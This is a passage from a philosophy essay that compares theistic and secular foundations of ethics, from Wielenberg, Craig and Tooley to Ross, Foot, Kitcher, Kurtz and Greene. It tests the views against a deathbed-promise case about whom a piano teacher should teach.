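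The argument also applies to duties. Craig finds it strange that the pain of a beating should make the beating wrong, but he believes that God's commands make acts wrong, and he needs to explain how. If he says that they just do, Wielenberg can say the same about the pain.

Some theists hold views close to Wielenberg's. In the special issue of Religions edited by Sterba, Whitley Kaufman argues that ethics must be grounded in God, but by "God" he means a transcendent source of moral authority, which need not be a person who gives commands. Wielenberg believes in moral truths that are not part of nature, so he would object more to calling this source "God" than to the idea itself.

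### What could break the parity

A theist can reply that even if both sides stop at something unexplained, one stopping point may be better than the other. Moral Apologetics' *Is God Necessary for Morality?* proposes asking which view explains morality best. The essay argues that it is unfair to make theists show that morality without God is impossible while atheists need only show that it is possible. The proposal is sensible, and God might be the better explanation in at least three ways.

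God might be a simpler foundation, because Wielenberg seems to need a long list of brute facts about pain, promises, cruelty and so on, where the theist needs one being. Someone who already believes in God on other grounds needs few extra assumptions to explain goodness through him. But someone who doesn't already believe has to assume that an all-powerful mind exists, that its nature is goodness and that its commands are duties. Simplicity is the one test on which the wellbeing axiom does well, because it is a single principle, but it loses that advantage if "wellbeing" covers a list of separate goods.

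Or God might supply the necessity that moral truths seem to have. Cruelty isn't wrong by luck, so its wrongness can't rest on something that might not have existed. Atheists can agree, and Moral Apologetics' *Mailbag* notes that one of them, Wielenberg, seems to want a necessary foundation too. The question is whether God exists necessarily and whether moral truths depend on him.

Tooley (2025), in *Is Ethics Without God Possible?*, argues that moral truths don't depend on God. He reasons that if pain is bad in itself, it is bad in every possible world, but God does not exist in every possible world, so in some worlds pain is bad and there is no God. To show that God does not exist in every possible world, Tooley attacks the ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from the idea of a perfect being. In Alvin Plantinga's version, if there could be a being that is perfect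 in every possible world, then there is one in ours. Tooley replaces "perfectly good" with "perfectly evil" and gets an argument of the same form for an all-powerful devil. The two arguments can't both be right, and Tooley concludes that both are wrong.

Tooley gives a good reason to distrust the ontological argument, but God could be necessary even if nobody can derive his existence from a definition. Tooley himself thinks that pain is necessarily bad, though not by definition. Even if God and the badness of pain are both necessary, one might depend on the other. For example, 7 is odd because it doesn't divide evenly by 2, and both facts are necessary. So Tooley hasn't refuted Craig. Necessity alone doesn't help the theist, though, because if God can exist necessarily without an explanation, pain can be necessarily bad without one.

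The theist's best hope is that God explains more. Johnson (2025), in *Whether God Exists Is Irrelevant to Ethics*, denies that he explains anything here, on the ground that supernatural explanations fail the ordinary tests of a good explanation. That dismisses the idea too quickly, since a God who made us and wished us well would affect at least some of what we ought to do. It is better to take the candidates one at a time:

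- **Duty.** God gives us someone to whom we owe our duties, which Harris's ranking of outcomes doesn't. But other people can also make demands of us, so this favours God over Harris more than over humanists in general.
- **The conflict between duty and self-interest.** Sidgwick saw that God could end this conflict, and Craig counts that in theism's favour. Humanism has no comparable answer. Elliott Crozat, also in Sterba's issue, thinks that ethics doesn't require God but that it is reasonable to suppose he exists so that some kinds of justice are possible. Still, we might live in a world where justice is never complete, and our wanting it to be complete is weak evidence that it will be.
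- **Equal worth.** If everyone bears God's image, everyone matters. But resemblance comes in degrees, and a saint presumably resembles God more than a swindler does. A theist needs some respect in which all people resemble God equally, and then a reason why that one settles their worth.
- **The badness of pain.** Here the humanist has the better explanation. What is wrong with a toothache seems to be how it feels, and it would be odd to say that the trouble with it is its failure to resemble God.

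None of this decides the matter for someone who already has good reason to believe in God. For anyone else, the gains seem too small to justify believing in him for the sake of ethics.

### Stopping at human nature

Gel gives another answer to Craig's charge of premature stopping, drawn from Aristotle. On this view every living thing has a nature with ends of its own, and a good human life is one that fulfils ours. We can't help seeking our own flourishing, even when we are badly wrong about where it lies, so stopping there is not like choosing mice or ants at random. God's commands, if there are any, are like a machine's manual, which tells us how to avoid breaking the machine but is worth following only because of how the machine works.

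Gel also makes good use of Craig's concession that, even if there were no God, there would be facts about what makes human beings well off. For an Aristotelian, those are the moral facts, so on this view Craig has granted that there would be moral facts without God. Craig could still argue, as Huffling does, that nothing has ends unless somebody designed it, and Gel agrees that Craig would have to prove this.

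Gel acknowledges that the view has drawbacks. It makes our duties depend on our desire to flourish, even if nobody can escape that desire. Duties also vary by species. Darwin thought that if people grew up in exactly the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. An Aristotelian might have to say that such killing would be right for bees that could reason. Gel's alternative is that all rational creatures have a dignity that forbids such killing, but he thinks an atheist would have trouble explaining where that dignity comes from.

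Like Anscombe's similar proposal, this does not support a duty to maximise wellbeing. Gel starts from each person's own flourishing and treats caring for others, especially family and friends, as part of living well.

Richard Carrier, another contributor to Sterba's issue, wants a morality that holds in every possible universe containing rational agents. He defines moral facts as the imperatives that override all others for such an agent, given what the agent wants, and concludes that God could know them but could not create them. Such imperatives may well exist, but unless every rational agent's deepest aims favour kindness, some of what Carrier calls moral facts could be sound advice to a tyrant on how to keep power.

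### Two foundations and three kinds of arbitrariness

People have used the word "arbitrary" for three complaints. The table shows how each applies to the wellbeing axiom and to the theory Craig and Adams share.

| Complaint | We ought to maximise human wellbeing | Goodness is God's nature, and duties are his commands |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deeper explains it | True, since it is an axiom | True of the claim that God's nature is what goodness is |
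| It depends on someone's will | No, for a moral realist; on people's attitudes, for a non-cognitivist | No for goodness; yes for any duty that God was free not to impose |
| No reason favours it over its rivals | False of the claim that wellbeing matters; a serious problem for "only", "human" and "maximise" | Depends on whether there is a God, and whether love would be good without him |

Neither foundation has a deeper explanation, so the lack of one is no reason to prefer either. Dependence on God's will is a problem for the simple theory that whatever God commands is right, but not for Craig or Adams. They can allow that God was free to choose, for example, which day of the week people should rest. Such a duty depends on his will in the way traffic rules depend on a legislature's, which few people find troubling.

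The theist has to defend more than the humanist does. A humanist can say that suffering is bad without a theory of where the universe came from. Anyone who rests ethics on God needs good evidence that he exists and is loving, and has to deal with the amount of suffering in the world, which Tooley and Sterba both regard as strong evidence against such a God.

But the wellbeing axiom is a much stronger claim than that suffering is bad. Wielenberg's parity argument helps most with claims that already seem certain, because a brute fact has no further justification to offset our doubts about it. The badness of agony seems certain enough to need none, but a duty to maximise human wellbeing does not, since it would require the surgeon to kill his visitor and the parent to give away the birthday money.

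## Humanist ethics without a single axiom

A humanist who doubts that we must always maximise wellbeing doesn't have to turn to God. Some secular philosophers think ethics has several starting points, some think it needs none, and one keeps the rule of maximising without treating it as an axiom. These views are easiest to compare on a single case.

Daniel, a piano teacher, is dying. He asks his friend Clara to give his last pupil, Sami, a year of free lessons, and she promises to do it. Nobody else hears of the promise. After the funeral, Clara meets Rosa, who would get slightly more out of the lessons, but Clara has time to teach only one of them. Suppose teaching Sami would add 1,000 units of wellbeing to the world and teaching Rosa would add 1,001, counting every effect on everyone, including Clara.

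Under the wellbeing axiom, Clara must teach Rosa. The figures already include any loss of trust from breaking the promise, so a defender can't avoid this conclusion by appealing to that loss. A desire theorist may add that keeping the promise would be good for Daniel even after his death, as publication was for Marta. That would change the totals, but the problem would return if we made Rosa's gain a little larger.

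### What a promise adds

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagined that keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone to whom he had promised nothing. He thought only a much bigger difference could justify breaking the promise, even if the extra unit would go to the man he had promised.

Utilitarians reply that the other effects are never equal. Suppose keeping the promise adds x units by strengthening trust, and breaking it removes y units by weakening trust. The totals are then 1,000 + x and 1,001 − y, so keeping the promise will usually give the higher total. Ross answered by raising the immediate benefit of breaking it to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z can be as small as we like. Subtracting y for the lost trust leaves 1,000 + x + z, which is z more than keeping the promise gives, so a utilitarian has to break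 it. He also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it can't affect anybody's trust in promises, but he thought the duty to keep it would remain.

His explanation was that maximisers recognise only one morally important relation between people, that of possible benefactor to possible beneficiary. Clara could benefit Rosa or Sami. But she also gave Daniel her word, and that past promise gives her a reason to act that doesn't depend on the consequences.

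Ross thought several facts of this kind produce duties, and he ended up with five basic ones:

- **Fidelity:** keeping our promises.
- **Reparation:** making up for wrongs we have done.
- **Gratitude:** repaying people who have helped us.
- **Beneficence:** doing as much good as we can.
- **Non-maleficence:** not harming others.

He called them prima facie duties. Each would settle what to do if nothing counted against it. If Rosa would die unless Clara spent the year nursing her, beneficence would outweigh fidelity and Clara should break her promise. She would still have reason to regret it and to make it up to Sami, because the duty to keep the promise remains even when another duty outweighs it.

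Critics complain that this is a heap of duties and not a theory. The philosopher David McNaughton replies in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* that the five duties explain many others. Lying, for example, is usually wrong because it harms people and because we implicitly promise to be truthful when we start a conversation. This also explains why lying is acceptable in a card game such as Cheat, where everyone has agreed to it and nobody gets hurt. A theory can have several basic principles and still be systematic, as Euclid's geometry is with its five axioms.

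The bigger difficulty is that there is no rule for weighing the duties against each other. Ross compared the task to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others. We can't calculate an overall verdict from the separate merits and faults, and we can never be certain that our verdict is right.

### Doing well as a human being

The British philosopher Philippa Foot told Baggini, in the interview *The Natural*, that she was a "card-carrying atheist". She also said that photographs of the Nazi camps had convinced her, early in her career, that the Nazis must in some way have been wrong and not merely different. It took her decades to find an account of morality that satisfied her.

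In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot argued that we judge people as we judge other living things, by what their kind needs. A hedgehog that runs from a predator instead of curling up is defective, even if it happens to escape. Human children are born helpless, so a parent who doesn't look after them is defective too. People also need to be able to rely on one another, so keeping promises is part of being a good human being, much as having deep roots is part of being a good oak.

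A person can do well in this sense and still lose their life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes Foot's example of a farm boy from the Sudetenland who chose execution over service in the SS. Foot thought his choice was rational, though disastrous for him, because practical reason includes responding to justice as well as to one's own interests.

Another of her examples closely resembles Clara's case. Moral Apologetics recounts that an anthropologist had promised a Malayan man never to photograph him, and later had the chance to take a valuable picture without being caught. Foot thought the anthropologist would have acted badly by taking it, even though it would have done no harm. For the same reason, Clara should teach Sami. But Foot didn't think promises were absolute, and allowed that even an unexpected chance to fulfil a long-held wish can outweigh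 a trivial promise.

The usual objection is that human nature isn't so nice. Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, argues that selection favours a mixture of virtue and vice. A deer with longer legs and less fat would be faster, but it would take longer to grow and have less energy in reserve, so selection produces deer of moderate speed. Similarly, people who never keep promises lose their partners, but people who always keep them miss the gains from cheating when nobody will find out. Clara's promise is the kind that selection would favour breaking, because Daniel is dead and nobody else knows about it.

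In *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, Moosavi reports worse examples from other critics, who cite evidence that natural selection has favoured prejudice against outsiders, a craving for dominance and, in some conditions, the killing of infants. Scientists dispute some of this evidence, but Moosavi thinks better research is very unlikely to show that the traits natural selection favoured match our idea of virtue.

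Foot's defenders reply that leaving the most descendants was never her standard. They argue that human beings live by reasoning about what to do, so we find out what is good for them by reasoning well, not by studying natural selection. Foot herself said that choosing to have no children need not be a defect. This reply avoids the ugly conclusions, but Moosavi asks what then makes the standard natural in the way that the standard for oaks and hedgehogs is. Jordan, who defends Foot, accepts that her standard goes beyond what is typical in nature but doesn't think this ruins her theory. It does weaken the comparison with oaks. Facts about human life, such as our long childhoods and our dependence on one another, still help to explain why care and promises matter so much to us.

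### Mending failures of altruism

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks ethics has no foundation to discover. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he describes it as something people invented and have been revising for tens of thousands of years. Our ancestors lived in small groups and cared about each other, but not reliably. One of them might keep all the meat or desert a companion, and the group then had to spend time making peace. Kitcher calls these lapses altruism failures, and thinks people developed moral rules to prevent them. Promising fits this account well, because it lets me count on your help tomorrow even if you don't feel like helping then.

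A moral code therefore makes progress when it does its job better. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay on *The Ethical Project*, the original job was to remedy altruism failures, and others arose later. In one of Kitcher's examples, some ancient codes let a victim's family take revenge on a wrongdoer's innocent relatives, and later codes punished only the wrongdoer.

In *A method for moral progress*, Kitcher (2022) describes moral progress as progress "from" problems rather than "to" an ideal. Doctors made progress by wiping out smallpox, and didn't need a picture of perfect health to aim at. Kitcher studies the abolition of slavery, the widening of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love, and wants to make such changes less bloody and less dependent on luck. He proposes that people discuss a moral problem with everyone it affects, or imagine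 doing so, getting the facts right and taking each person's wishes seriously.

Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* presents this as a method for moral practice, not a theory, so it doesn't give Clara an immediate answer. But people discussing deathbed promises probably wouldn't agree to allow breaking them for a tiny gain, since any of those people might one day need to rely on such a promise.

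We still need to know what makes a change progress. Buchanan, in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, argues that Kitcher wavers between saying that ethics is for remedying altruism failures to avoid their social costs and saying that it is simply for remedying them. Suppose a society controls its slaves so completely that they never rebel or even work slowly. If ethics is only for avoiding social costs, freeing them may not be progress. If it is for remedying altruism failures whether or not they have social costs, freeing the slaves is progress, but then we are assuming that their suffering matters in itself.

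In *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) also doubt that history contains the long-term progress Kitcher needs to avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is". Kitcher acknowledges, in a reply to other critics, that they doubt anyone can reconstruct the early history of ethics.

Even a perfect history would not answer Clara's question. It could explain what causes people to keep promises, but Clara wants a reason to keep them, and the London Review of Books essay on *The Ethical Project* distinguishes causes from reasons. Kitcher's discussion could supply a reason, but only because it has to include everybody and take each person seriously. That requirement itself looks like a moral principle, and a slave-owner would reject it.

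### Decencies tested by experience

Paul Kurtz, an American philosopher who helped write the second Humanist Manifesto in 1973, held the view closest to that of humanist organisations. In *Forbidden Fruit* (1988) he set out what he called the common moral decencies, which include telling the truth, keeping promises, being dependable, not injuring people, showing gratitude and being fair. Kurtz thought that people nearly everywhere had come to recognise them, with or without religion, because communities can hardly survive without them. He treated them as general rules that allow exceptions, and thought we should test them by how they affect people's lives. Clara should therefore teach Sami, because one extra unit of wellbeing is far too little to justify an exception.

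Fred Edwords gives a similar account in the American Humanist Association's *The Human Basis Of Laws And Ethics*. He imagines a man, Adam, alone on a planet. Some things are good or bad for Adam because he has needs, but there are no rules of conduct until Eve arrives and they have to cooperate. Edwords compares moral rules to traffic laws, which people make and can change. Speed limits still aren't arbitrary, because they depend on the human wish to survive and on the physics of braking.

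The comparison works well for speed limits, where everybody wants the same thing, but less well when a rule benefits some people at the expense of others. Slavery suited slave-owners for centuries, and they could have said that experience supported it. Kurtz knew that agreement had limits. Van den Berg (2011), in *Harming others*, quotes his remark that "moral insight is not equally distributed" and that some people apply it only to their own circle. But then we need some way to tell insight from prejudice other than how common a rule is.

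Kurtz's test also needs a standard. If a decency passes because it makes people's lives go better, then wellbeing is the foundation and the decencies are only rules of thumb. If a decency can pass for other reasons, such as respecting a person's dignity, then Kurtz has several basic values and has to weigh them, as Ross did. Humanist Manifesto III also leaves open whether welfare is the only foundation or inherent worth is another.

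### Wellbeing as a common currency

The American psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene accepts the rule of maximising but defends it differently. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), he imagines several tribes of herders who settle the same new pasture. Each tribe has a morality that prevents selfishness among its own members. One divides everything equally, for example, while another lets each family keep what it earns. Feelings about fairness and loyalty help the members of each tribe cooperate but cause fights between tribes, because each tribe finds the others' rules outrageous.

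Greene thinks the tribes need a common currency, meaning a value they all share and can use to compare their competing claims. He proposes happiness, counted impartially, because everybody cares about the quality of their experience and almost everybody can see the point of not favouring one side. He recommends this as the best available way for people with different moralities to live together, not as the moral truth, so he doesn't need to show that it is self-evident.

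Greene also thinks we should trust our moral feelings in everyday life, where the main danger is selfishness, and calculate only when moral communities disagree. Clara should therefore normally keep her word without calculating. But if she somehow knew that the figures were right, Greene's standard would favour Rosa. He could discount our discomfort with this result, as maximisers discount our horror at the surgeon who kills his visitor.

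However, a value everyone shares may not be the one everyone puts first. A Catholic who opposes euthanasia cares about happiness, but doesn't think that enough happiness could make it right to kill a patient. She accepts the weak reading of the axiom, that wellbeing always counts for something, but Greene's proposal requires the strong one. People can also settle disputes without a common currency. Catholics and Protestants in Europe eventually stopped fighting over religion largely by granting each other rights, without ever agreeing how to weigh a true faith against a happy life.

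Greene replies that appeals to rights usually just restate the disagreement, and that the feelings behind them can respond to irrelevant details. In his experiments, about a third of people approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, but nearly two-thirds approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. This is good evidence that pushing by hand affects people's judgement more than it should. It doesn't show that the man has no right to his life, and it isn't relevant to Clara's promise, which involves no violence.

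### More judgements, less guidance

The table shows what each view implies for Clara when Rosa's gain is one unit larger than Sami's.

| View | Whom should Clara teach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing axiom | Rosa | It produces more wellbeing |
| Ross | Sami | The promise has weight of its own, and one unit is too little to outweigh it |
| Foot | Sami | Breaking her word would be acting badly as a human being, even if it hurt nobody |
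| Kitcher | Probably Sami | Those affected would be unlikely to accept a rule that cancelled such promises for so little |
| Kurtz | Sami | Promise-keeping is a common decency, and the gain doesn't justify an exception |
| Greene | Sami in practice; Rosa if the figures are certain | Ordinary honesty usually works best, but happiness is the final standard |

All these views imply that Clara should break the promise if Rosa would otherwise die. The hard cases lie in between. Suppose that teaching Rosa would produce 1,300 units. The wellbeing axiom still determines what Clara should do, but Ross, Foot and Kurtz would all tell her to think carefully and decide, and two careful people might decide differently.

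The case of a surgeon who could kill one visitor to save five patients raises the same problem. Ross held that not harming people is a stricter duty than helping them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) notes that he allowed exceptions when the good very substantially outweighed the harm, and he didn't say whether five lives would be enough. McNaughton suggests that Ross's theory has room for a firmer limit, under which no amount of good could justify certain serious harms, such as killing an innocent child.

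The axiom's advantage here is smaller than it looks. In real life Clara wouldn't have the figures 1,000 and 1,300, and she would have to guess how two children's lives might go. Ross called the claim that hedonism supplies an easily usable test "quite illusory". Anyone who thinks wellbeing includes both knowledge and pleasure also has to weigh one against the other, with no more of a formula than Ross had for weighing duties. Ross also agreed that we should do the most good where no promise, debt or injury is involved, so he would send the lifeboat to the five people rather than the one.

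Pluralism, the view that there are several basic principles, clearly fits our considered judgements better than a single principle does. It can explain why Clara should keep her word and why Ruth's brother owes her £500. But a theory that adds a new duty whenever a case goes against it will fit any set of judgements, including bad ones. Van den Berg, himself a humanist, objects to relying on moral intuitions at all, pointing out that many people have felt sure that men are superior to women. Ross's answer to such objections was that we should reject a conviction when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better, which is close to what Rawls later called reflective equilibrium. The belief in male superiority does badly by that test, but the belief that promises bind us does well, and even utilitarians usually try to explain it rather than deny it.

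### Is the list arbitrary, or the weighing?

Ross insisted that there was "nothing arbitrary" about his duties, because each rests on a fact that plainly matters, such as having made a promise or hurt someone. He was right that they don't depend on anyone's will. They lack a deeper explanation, but so do the wellbeing axiom, Wielenberg's brute moral facts and the theist's claim about God's nature. Having five unexplained principles is less tidy than having one, but it doesn't make any of them less credible.

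It is harder to say why these five belong on the list and others don't. McNaughton points out that if other people's past kindness gives us a duty of gratitude, their past cruelty might equally give us a duty of revenge, and nothing in the structure of Ross's list rules this out. Many societies have considered revenge a sacred duty. A pluralist can argue that revenge looks much less like a duty once we set aside deterring crime and protecting victims, whereas gratitude still looks like one without its useful effects. Other people can examine that reason, so the list isn't arbitrary in the damaging sense, although its defenders have to argue for each item separately.

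The charge has more force against the weighing. If Clara decides that 1,300 units are enough to release her from the promise and a friend disagrees, neither can cite a principle that settles it. But a judgement made without a formula need not be arbitrary. A teacher marking essays has no fixed rate for trading originality against accuracy, yet she can give reasons for her marks, and experienced teachers agree about most essays, though they disagree about some near a boundary. Judgements about duties are similar. Only people who already accept a theory that requires it think one extra unit releases Clara from her promise, and hardly anyone thinks she should let Rosa die.

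Near the boundary there may be no best answer, or none that anyone can find. People could then choose whichever answer favours them, which a single principle was supposed to prevent. Consistency limits this freedom but doesn't remove it. If Clara thinks 1,300 units would release her from a promise, she has to accept the same excuse from someone who made an equally serious promise to her.
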